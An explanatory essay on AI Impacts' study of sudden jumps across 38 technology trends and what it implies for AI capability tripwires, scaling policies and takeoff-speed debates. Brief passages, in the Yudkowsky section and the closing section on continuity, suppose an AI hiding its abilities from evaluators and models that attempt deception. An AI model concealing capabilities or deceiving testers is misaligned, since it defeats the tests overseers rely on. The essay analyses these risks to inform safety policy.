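# AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress and what it implies for AI capability tripwires

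## Why sudden progress matters for capability tripwires

A capability tripwire is a level of ability at which an AI developer has promised to have particular safeguards in place. The promise is called an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing the model, or building its successor, until they are. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. All of these policies depend on progress being gradual enough for tests to pick up signs of a dangerous capability some time before a model has it.

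Whether that assumption holds depends partly on whether AI can advance in leaps. If a capability rises in small steps, its developer can see danger approaching, but if the next model is suddenly far better than the last, it may already be dangerous by the time the developer notices. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by Katja Grace and colleagues, sought to find out how often technologies leap by searching 38 historical trends for sudden jumps.

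### How an if-then commitment works

Capability tripwires took shape as "responsible scaling policies", which METR proposed to AI developers in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the policies were meant to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. A developer would say in advance which test results would make further scaling unsafe, how it would catch early warning signs, and whether it was prepared to pause. METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only where dangerous capabilities turned up. It credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, a researcher who has also argued that AI will advance continuously.

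Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the proposal and who disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, wrote an introduction to such policies, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). He credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. His extended example is a future model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. With its help, a malicious person with a general education, modest means and no relevant expertise would have a substantial chance of producing such a weapon. Few people have that expertise now, and fewer still would want to use it this way, so making such a model widely available would greatly increase the number of people able to do serious harm.

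The ability to give such advice is the tripwire. If a model has it, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do these things should not release or even store such a model. The ban on storing matters for the argument about jumps because some of the safeguards must then exist before the model does.

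Testing directly for the tripwire would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so developers use approximations. An expensive one would have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help. The most common tests are far simpler, such as checking whether the model can answer questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon, so a model that does badly is very unlikely to be a capable adviser, but one that does well may or may not be.

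Because the tests are easier than the dangerous tasks, the developer can act when a model nears the tripwire, before it crosses. The buffer is the gap between the test result that warns the developer and the dangerous capability. The warning time is how long AI progress takes to cross that gap, minus any delay in noticing the result.

The scheme works as intended only if warning time is longer than the time needed to prepare the safeguards. This condition is demanding by design. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that a risk deserves an if-then commitment only if its safeguards are difficult, since a developer can adopt cheap and quick ones as soon as the risk looks plausible. His examples of difficult safeguards are making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, which was an unsolved research problem when he wrote, and protecting weights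 against thieves who may have help from insiders.

In 2023, Anthropic was preparing stronger safeguards against misuse and theft (Anthropic 2023). It switched them on twenty months later, in May 2025 (Anthropic 2026). The work may not have needed all of that time, because the company was waiting for a model that might require the safeguards, but the case still suggests a preparation time closer to a year than to a month.

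A developer that runs out of warning time can also pause, and the early policies contained promises to do so. But pausing is expensive and doesn't slow a company's competitors. It also helps only if the alarm comes before the dangerous model exists.

### A simple model of warning time

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how jumps reduce warning time. Suppose the capability can be expressed as a single quantity that doubles every *d* months. The developer sets the alarm at 1/*B* of the dangerous level, so *B* is the size of the buffer, and runs its tests every *t* months. At some point, one new model exceeds the trend by a factor of *J*.

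In the worst case the developer runs a test when the capability is a hair below the alarm level, and sees nothing. From there the capability has to grow by a factor of *B* to become dangerous. The jump supplies a factor of *J* immediately, ordinary growth has to supply only the remaining *B*/*J*, and that takes *d* × log₂(*B*/*J*) months. The developer spends the first *t* of those months unaware, until the next test. So:

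worst-case warning time = *d* × log₂(*B*/*J*) − *t*

Suppose a capability doubles every six months, the alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, and tests are run every three months. Without a jump, the capability takes two doublings, or twelve months, to grow from the alarm level to the dangerous level. A test may detect the crossing of the alarm level up to three months late, so the developer has at least nine months of warning. A twofold jump removes one doubling and reduces the minimum warning to three months. A fourfold jump removes the whole buffer, and the alarm may then come up to three months after the dangerous capability. The table also covers slower and faster growth, with the same buffer and test schedule.

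| Capability doubles every | No jump | Twofold jump | Fourfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 months | 9 months | none |
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | none |
| 3 months | 3 months | none | none |

Fast, steady progress can shorten a developer's warning as much as a sudden jump can. A developer whose field doubles every three months without a jump has the same three months of warning as one whose field doubles every six months and then jumps twofold.

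The obvious remedy is a wider buffer, meaning a higher ratio of the dangerous level to the alarm level. If safeguards take a year to prepare and capability doubles every six months with no jump, the ratio in the model has to be a little under six. Allowing for a twofold jump doubles the ratio to about 11. Allowing instead for growth that turns out twice as fast squares the original ratio, to 32. An alarm set that low would go off for AI models that are far from dangerous. METR raised this concern in 2023, when it was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly sounding false alarms.

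Real policies have had the same elements, though the companies measured the gap between tests largely in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Karnofsky quotes it, called for tests at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm at one test could have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the buffer ran out. That margin was meant to let training continue safely while the tests ran, and it is hard to see how it could also have covered a year of building safeguards.

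Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, left less room between the alarm and the threshold. Google planned to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and it sized the buffer to match those intervals. On a smooth trend, this ensures that one alarm comes before the threshold but guarantees little time after the alarm. Google said that if the safeguards were not ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Both companies relied on the buffer to raise the alarm in time, and on the option of stopping to give them most of the time to prepare.

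### Three ways a tripwire can fail

In the worked example, the tripwire fails because a jump carries a model across the buffer between one test and the next. The companies knew of this danger from the start. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model halfway through training takes effort, and serious tests are slow. Anthropic's 2023 policy cited the resulting risk of "overshooting" a threshold as the reason for having a buffer.

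A jump in capability can also come from outside the training run. Karnofsky notes that a model that seems to lack a dangerous capability may show it when someone prompts the model differently, fine-tunes it or gives it better tools. A buffer that a company measures in effective compute protects against a jump in compute, but offers much less protection if one skill, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, improves abruptly while compute grows smoothly.

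Smooth progress can also be too fast. If a field moves to a lasting higher rate of progress (a growth-rate change), the developer may have half the warning it planned for, or less, even if every later model sits exactly on the new trend. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to test more often or move its alarm thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. A developer can see a growth-rate change in its own data if it looks often enough, but there may be no sign of a jump beforehand.

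The remaining way a tripwire can fail is that it triggers in time but nobody can tell what the result means. This problem has little to do with how suddenly capabilities improve. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them, and that passing them is not a clear sign of danger. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave it as one reason for revising its policy that month.

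The natural response to ambiguous results is to run harder tests. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the most demanding tests that a developer could run in principle, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. But demanding tests take time, and in the model above, each month spent waiting for a result reduces the warning time as much as a month between tests does. Anthropic ran into this problem when it supported a long laboratory trial, because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Fast progress therefore makes ambiguous results harder to resolve, even when it involves no jump.

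Of the three problems, only the jump past the buffer involves discontinuity, meaning abrupt progress well ahead of the past trend. Showing that AI progress is never discontinuous would remove that problem but leave the other two. One of those is the ambiguous test result, which Anthropic says is the problem that has caused trouble so far.

### Why AI Impacts began counting jumps

AI Impacts took up the question in 2015 for a different purpose, to find out whether AI would leap to human-level ability or approach it gradually. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, founded the project. Nuclear weapons were already a striking precedent for a sudden leap. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive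 twice as effective as TNT, and five years later there were nuclear weapons.

A single dramatic case is weak evidence of how often technologies jump suddenly. AI Impacts wanted a base rate, the frequency of jumps across many technologies, as a starting estimate for AI before considering what is special about it. The group gave two reasons for studying this. People who thought about AI risk disagreed about how likely a jump was, and evidence might help settle the question. A jump would also arguably make advanced AI arrive sooner than predicted and be more disruptive and dangerous, in which case researchers would do better to study how to prepare for it or get warning of it than to extrapolate current trends.

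In August 2015, AI Impacts (2015) said that it knew of only two cases of abrupt progress, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and offered between $50 and $500 for each good new one. It already measured each case by how many years of progress at the earlier rate had happened at once, and put the figure for nuclear weapons at about 6,000.

AI Impacts last substantially updated the study in April 2020, more than three years before METR's post, and chose what to count without any buffer or testing schedule in mind. It recorded a jump only if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. In the worked example above, where capability doubles every six months, the fourfold jump that wipes out all warning is worth one year of progress. A ten-year jump at that pace would be twenty doublings, an improvement of about a million times.

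## The AI Impacts study of 38 technology trends

A figure such as "ten years of progress" means nothing without an earlier trend to compare it with, and most of the study's work went into finding old records and deciding what trend they formed. Several people contributed between 2015 and 2019. Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the final version's main authors.

### How the researchers measured a jump

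AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists their sources as the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a search of Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Each suggestion then needed a metric with data behind it. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, the metric could be the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day or the cost of cleaning it, and one of these may jump while the other doesn't. The researchers set many cases aside for lack of data, and about fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

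At each new data point, they decided what the trend had been until then. They assumed either linear growth (the same amount each year) or exponential growth (the same percentage each year) unless the data clearly showed something else. One surprising record did not change the rate they expected, but after two in a row they started a new, faster trend. For a linear trend, the calculation was:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the previous value

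Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, a field that stalls for a century and then catches up to its old trend in one step has no discontinuity, though the step might well surprise people who had got used to the stall.

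In the last step, a researcher judged subjectively whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and the study calls only the clear departures robust. For example, Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, which is a jump of 1,465 years by the formula. But there was hardly any trend to break, and on the first voyage he had not known where he was going.

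### What they found

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity (ten years or more) and 15 had a large one (a hundred years or more). AI Impacts counted 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Twenty of the 88 passed the robustness test, and 14 of those were large. These 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause discontinuities in several trends.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
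|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, German long-range artillery | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
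| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

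Some famous inventions did not produce a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in US syphilis deaths equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths were falling fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Particle accelerators and telecommunications bandwidth improved smoothly.

The nuclear figure is higher than the 6,000 years that the group estimated in 2015. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures each explosive by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5 and the best explosive of 1942 a little under 2, so the metric had been doubling roughly every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, or eleven more doublings in three years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still put the jump at more than 3,000 years.

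The jump disappears if the metric is cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400, and the same explosive energy from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with the Manhattan Project's development costs included. The price data are thin, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they don't suggest that the first nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive power. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, so progress on that metric will be smooth if there are plenty of small improvements to find.

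Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the trend in explosives. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before 1945, and America tried to build them almost as soon as it realized it could. The case study attributes the jump more to the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy than to the more obvious explanation, that a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material.

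The study's two AI trends were much smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* followed the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress, only a four-year jump in 2008. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two earlier years of data.

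The study would not have counted a four-year jump like the one in chess as a discontinuity, but such a jump would easily have exceeded the one-year buffer in the earlier worked example. The results are therefore less reassuring for tripwires than they sound.

### Patterns that bear on warning

Someone might have predicted the jump in transatlantic speed that came with the first non-stop flight. Ocean liners were the fastest way across until 1919, and their record speed had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, competing for a newspaper's cash prize, flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at 106 knots. At the liners' rate of improvement, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. After subtracting the years since 1909, the flight was a jump of 351 years of progress.

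Aircraft had made no such leap in speed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the liner record of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for the study to record. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes therefore got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and all of that improvement showed up at once when they could fly far enough to cross.

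The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out very fast to cross the Atlantic. Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft in the weapons trend flew at 288. Any missile that made it across was bound to beat the record by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast the jump.

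An AI developer may face the same problem if a dangerous task needs several skills at once. A test of the whole task could show no progress for years while most of the skills improve, then show a jump when the last one is good enough. Tests of the separate skills would give earlier warning, provided the developer knows which skills the task requires. For most of the 1930s, nobody knew what a nuclear weapon would require.

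Grace also found that jumps tend to accompany sharp changes in the rate of progress. About 15 of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions in both directions. After the jump in ship size with the *Great Eastern*, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, while land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles an hour each year to gaining 164 without ever jumping ten years ahead of the overall trend. If the association is real, a developer who has just seen a jump should also expect the next buffer to run out sooner.

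The number of discontinuities also depended heavily on the kind of metric. The researchers classed 16 trends as "product features", qualities that are good to have but aren't the point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, or 4.6 per trend. Six trends measured something close to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and they had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

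This fits the idea that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest, and the histories of some of the jumps support it. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was so inaccurate that it could only be aimed at something the size of a city, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. But data on purpose-related metrics is harder to find, so the researchers may have missed jumps in them. If the pattern carries over to AI, progress should be smoother in the general usefulness that developers are selling than in a hazardous skill that a model acquires incidentally.

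### Three base rates

AI Impacts found that the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust discontinuity in any one year. On average, 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities, and these accounted for 14% of the total progress in the average trend.

The choice between the first two can change the estimate about fiftyfold. A 0.1% chance per year adds up to about 0.5% over five years. But a field that sets four new records a year adds twenty data points in that time, and if each has a 1.4% chance of being a large robust jump, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%.

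Neither figure suits AI well. The yearly rate is probably too low because it includes long stretches of history when very little was happening. It falls to about 0.02% if one pools the years of all the trends instead of averaging their individual rates. The rate per data point is probably too high because historical records were often years or decades apart. An AI model released three months after its predecessor seems less likely to make a historic leap than a bridge that beats a much older one.

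The 14% figure is the most relevant to tripwires. Grace interprets it as the chance that any given level of progress arrives as part of a large robust jump. A tripwire is set at one such level, so on this reading a technology has about a one in seven chance of jumping past it instead of reaching it gradually.

All three rates also count only jumps of at least a hundred years. At best, they indicate how often a technology breaks dramatically from its past, and they don't measure how often the much smaller jumps that would defeat a buffer occur.

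### How far to trust the rates

The researchers looked for jumps, so they presumably found more than a random set of trends would contain. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. The true rate could still be higher, because the group examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed to the study, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that had not been compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and rated whether each had plausibly had a discontinuity and how big it was. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not, and called 12 of the discontinuities big. Sempere guessed that a third of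 the big ones would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The comparable figure in the AI Impacts study is 32% of trends.

The lower figure avoids one bias, but the measurements behind it are much weaker. Sempere mostly read each technology's Wikipedia entry and made a judgement, and the one-third figure is a guess. Sempere also thought that AI Impacts' robustness test excluded some real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, because good data were lacking. For AI in particular, Sempere raised the estimate to about 30%, but admitted having no principled way to derive that number.

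Korzekwa replied that the two percentages measure different things. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of trends with a large robust jump among cases the group had picked out as promising. Korzekwa also noticed that Sempere's categories varied widely in breadth, from robotics to condoms. A field as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI might be best thought of as a similarly broad field, which would make a jump somewhere in it more likely, but many such jumps would be harmless. Korzekwa was not worried about a jump in AI's ability to diagnose cancer, but was more worried about one in its ability to predict geopolitics.

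The sizes of the jumps are also less certain than they look in the table, because they depend on the curve the researchers chose. The size of British warships grew more like a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. Measured against a hyperbola, the 11 discontinuities the study found in warship tonnage disappear, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from 400 years to 11 or 13. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an earlier check on some of the cases, measured the same ship by length and put it about 40 years ahead of its time. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend in round-the-world travel times if progress is measured in hours, but 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress.

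Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, separates describing a jump in hindsight from predicting progress as it happens, and says the study mostly did the former. When the aeroplane arrived, progress in steamships looked as if it might be exponential, and only later voyages showed that it was linear. Redoing the 1919 calculation with exponential growth between the same two liner records cuts the jump from 351 years to about 100. The first telegraph cable had worked very badly, for about a month, so a sensible person forecasting the second in 1865 would have ignored the trend line and asked when somebody would get a normal cable working.

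Hindsight can also make a jump look more predictable than it was. Korzekwa suggests that in 1945 nobody may have known the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes. The same problem affects the threshold pattern, because forecasters can use it only if they can see the component trends at the time.

Grace expected many details to change with further work, but would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. That seems reasonable, since most of the events are far outside any plausible trend. The percentages deserve less confidence because they depend on which trends the researchers happened to include.

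The study changed Grace's mind. In 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low". By 2020, Grace had concluded that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". One reader who returned to Grace's post after two years was surprised to see so many jumps in it, having remembered it as showing that they barely happen at all.

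## Arguments over whether AI will follow the historical pattern

Someone could accept every figure in the AI Impacts study and still expect sudden jumps in AI progress, because AI may differ from technologies such as bridges and explosives in a way that makes jumps likely. Researchers were arguing about this well before the study was finished, mostly in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do.

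### Is AI special?

By early 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps, equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It concluded that such jumps are rare, so there was no reason to expect one in AGI development without special knowledge of AGI. It then reviewed eleven arguments that AGI is an exception and found none strong enough to raise its estimate of the likelihood of a jump, though it considered the question open.

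The best known of these arguments is based on human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids, though they are close in evolutionary terms. A modest change in design seems to have had enormous results, and AI researchers might stumble on a similar change. AI Impacts replied that evolution favoured short-term physical and social success, not the things humans turned out to be good at, and that by this standard humans may not be unusually far ahead of earlier hominids. Someone aiming for human-like success from the start could probably make an agent with a chimp-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat worse. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, and less to individual intelligence.

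Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. A simple technology can arrive in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step is a huge advance. AI Impacts pointed out that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even among simple inventions. It also considered the possibility that deep learning is already that algorithm. The remaining work would then mostly be adding hardware, which would traditionally suggest continuous progress.

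The argument from payoff thresholds is that a technology's effects may jump even though the technology itself improves smoothly. Boats, for example, get gradually better until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts responded with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, with no great jump in value for money.

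That is a reasonable answer about economic value, but it doesn't help with tripwires, because the bullet's speed still jumps in the example, and a test for a dangerous capability measures something more like bullet speed than value for money. The group also later found real cases of the island problem, such as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

The 2018 argument relied heavily on discontinuities being rare. By 2020, AI Impacts had gone from about five verified cases to 20 that it judged robust, so an argument that AI is special now needs less evidence. The higher count also weakens some of the group's replies to individual arguments, including the one about simple inventions, which relied on the same rarity. The reply about human evolution doesn't depend on the count.

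### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would probably advance continuously because of how people develop valuable technologies. His first premise is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will probably have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. His second premise is that the slightly worse AI would be almost as useful for economic growth and military advantage. If both premises are true, AI will have transformed the world before the most powerful systems arrive.

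The argument also depends on people noticing the opportunity. Christiano expected them to see AGI coming and invest heavily. He argued that if a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform it, because they would have made enormous profits during those six months.

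Under Christiano's proposed test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be far faster than any economic growth people have lived through, and AI would affect the world sooner than if weak systems did little until a sudden leap. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the one before but the slope is still deadly. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted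 by economic value, to all of them.

Christiano thought history mostly supported his view and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be fairly persuaded of a leap in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for expecting one from nuclear weapons. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

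AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for precedents for a fast takeoff by this test and found two apparent ones. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken four thousand years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, at about the time farming began, although no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less. This suggests that economic growth has sometimes accelerated more abruptly than Christiano's definition of slow takeoff allows, but the evidence is weak because estimates of output that far back are very rough.

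A more serious problem for tripwires is that the test measures the whole economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how AI could improve gradually from a small base but have no major effect on total output until it is about to transform everything. Takeoff would then count as fast even though the technology never jumped. A developer testing its own models could see that progress long before an economist could.

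### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been predicting very rapid AI progress since at least 2008. In September 2021 he went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat, then debated it with Christiano.

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be weaker precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached criticality in Chicago, it was almost critical and of no practical use. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He thought Christiano kept assuming that having most of a technology must bring a good part of its impact.

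Yudkowsky expected AI's ability to improve itself to have a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's premise doesn't specify how long before. Christiano seemed to mean five years, but the premise would be just as true if it were five days.

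This is the most important point in the exchange for tripwires, because a mediocre system that appears five days before a dangerous one provides no useful warning. Christiano expected a longer gap because he thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as fast as they were, so its ability should double in about a year at that point. He saw no reason why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He imagined progress then accelerating continuously, with doubling times of twelve months, then six, then three.

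If progress in a dangerous capability sped up even that much, a developer with a fourfold buffer and tests every three months could get as little as three months' warning, down from a minimum of 21.

Yudkowsky also gave reasons why powerful AI might have little visible effect before a disaster. Governments might take years to approve self-driving cars or new medicines, however capable AI became. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious until it was confident it could hide everything. Slow regulation would make Christiano's economic test unreliable without affecting laboratory tests, but an AI that hid its abilities could make both unreliable.

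Alexander also objected that a trend may look smooth only in hindsight. He gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. A historian who later found the right measure would see a constant rate of progress.

One commenter noted that OpenAI's GPT language models mostly continued an existing trend on a benchmark of how well models predict text. Another, Gwern, replied that no one could tell from the trend which score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky added that people could identify such thresholds from a smooth trend only if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets. Christiano objected that if Yudkowsky cared about something other than benchmark scores, such as the jobs AI does or what people pay for it, he should name it, and Christiano would predict gradual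 progress there too.

I think both have a point here, though they are answering different questions.

 

A measure of danger could rise gradually, as Christiano argues, even if nobody knows in advance what level is dangerous, as Yudkowsky argues. Setting a tripwire requires both the measure and that level.

### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky still objected that Christiano had chosen his comparisons selectively. Progress is smooth in mature manufacturing industries, where many competitors add small improvements every year, but AI might be more like the first aeroplane or the first nuclear reactor. Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a new analogy and neither can win.

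Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a clear break in trend. Christiano said that such breaks happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected AGI to emerge from an industry that had invested trillions of dollars, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer. Yudkowsky replied that the money might go to the wrong place, and that the decisive AI might come from a neglected area of AI research, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane came from a neglected part of the enormous transport industry.

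Christiano and Yudkowsky answered each other directly on human evolution. Christiano argued, much as AI Impacts did, that evolution didn't select chimps for usefulness, whereas AI companies will try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky agreed that this should change the shape of the curve of progress somewhat. But he argued that a few genetic changes had still turned an ape brain into one that could eventually design nuclear plants, so there must be places where a small change in design brings a large gain in general ability. This shows that such a leap is possible, but not that AI developers will find one before they build weaker systems that are already very useful. Christiano's point makes the leap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

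Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly talked past each other about what would count as evidence. Christiano predicted steadily rising usefulness and revenue, while Yudkowsky thought economic output could stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. Alexander notes that the two predictions look the same until then. They eventually found a bet to make, on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their forecasts differed only a little, and Alexander couldn't say how the bet bore on the main dispute.

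### What continuity does for a tripwire

If AI abilities grow continuously, there must be systems in between the harmless and the dangerous ones. For example, some models will try to deceive people while they are still bad at it. A developer that tests for deception throughout training should catch one of these models before building one that deceives well. The developer can then study the weaker model, slow down or stop.

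Continuity guarantees that these in-between systems will exist, but they may not last long enough for anyone to test them. Ensuring enough time also requires a limit on how steep the curve can get, a property mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. If a developer knows the fastest rate at which a capability can double, the earlier formula gives a guaranteed minimum warning time. Without a limit, a continuous curve could still cross the whole buffer in an afternoon. The case for tripwires therefore depends on such a limit, which neither Christiano's premises nor the absence of literal jumps can establish.

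AlphaGo's advance looks less abrupt when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against calendar time. A developer that tests repeatedly during training may therefore see gradual improvement, even if the release looks like a sudden jump to outsiders.

The same disagreement came up over Anthropic's 2023 policy. Vaniver, in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP*, praised parts of the policy but questioned its core assumption that a developer can either predict capabilities or find them by testing before release. Tests can't prove that a capability is absent, and Vaniver thought capabilities might appear suddenly at an unknown time. By the time testers found one, it might be too late to secure the model, even if the company stopped training at once. Thieves might also infer from the pause that there was something worth stealing.

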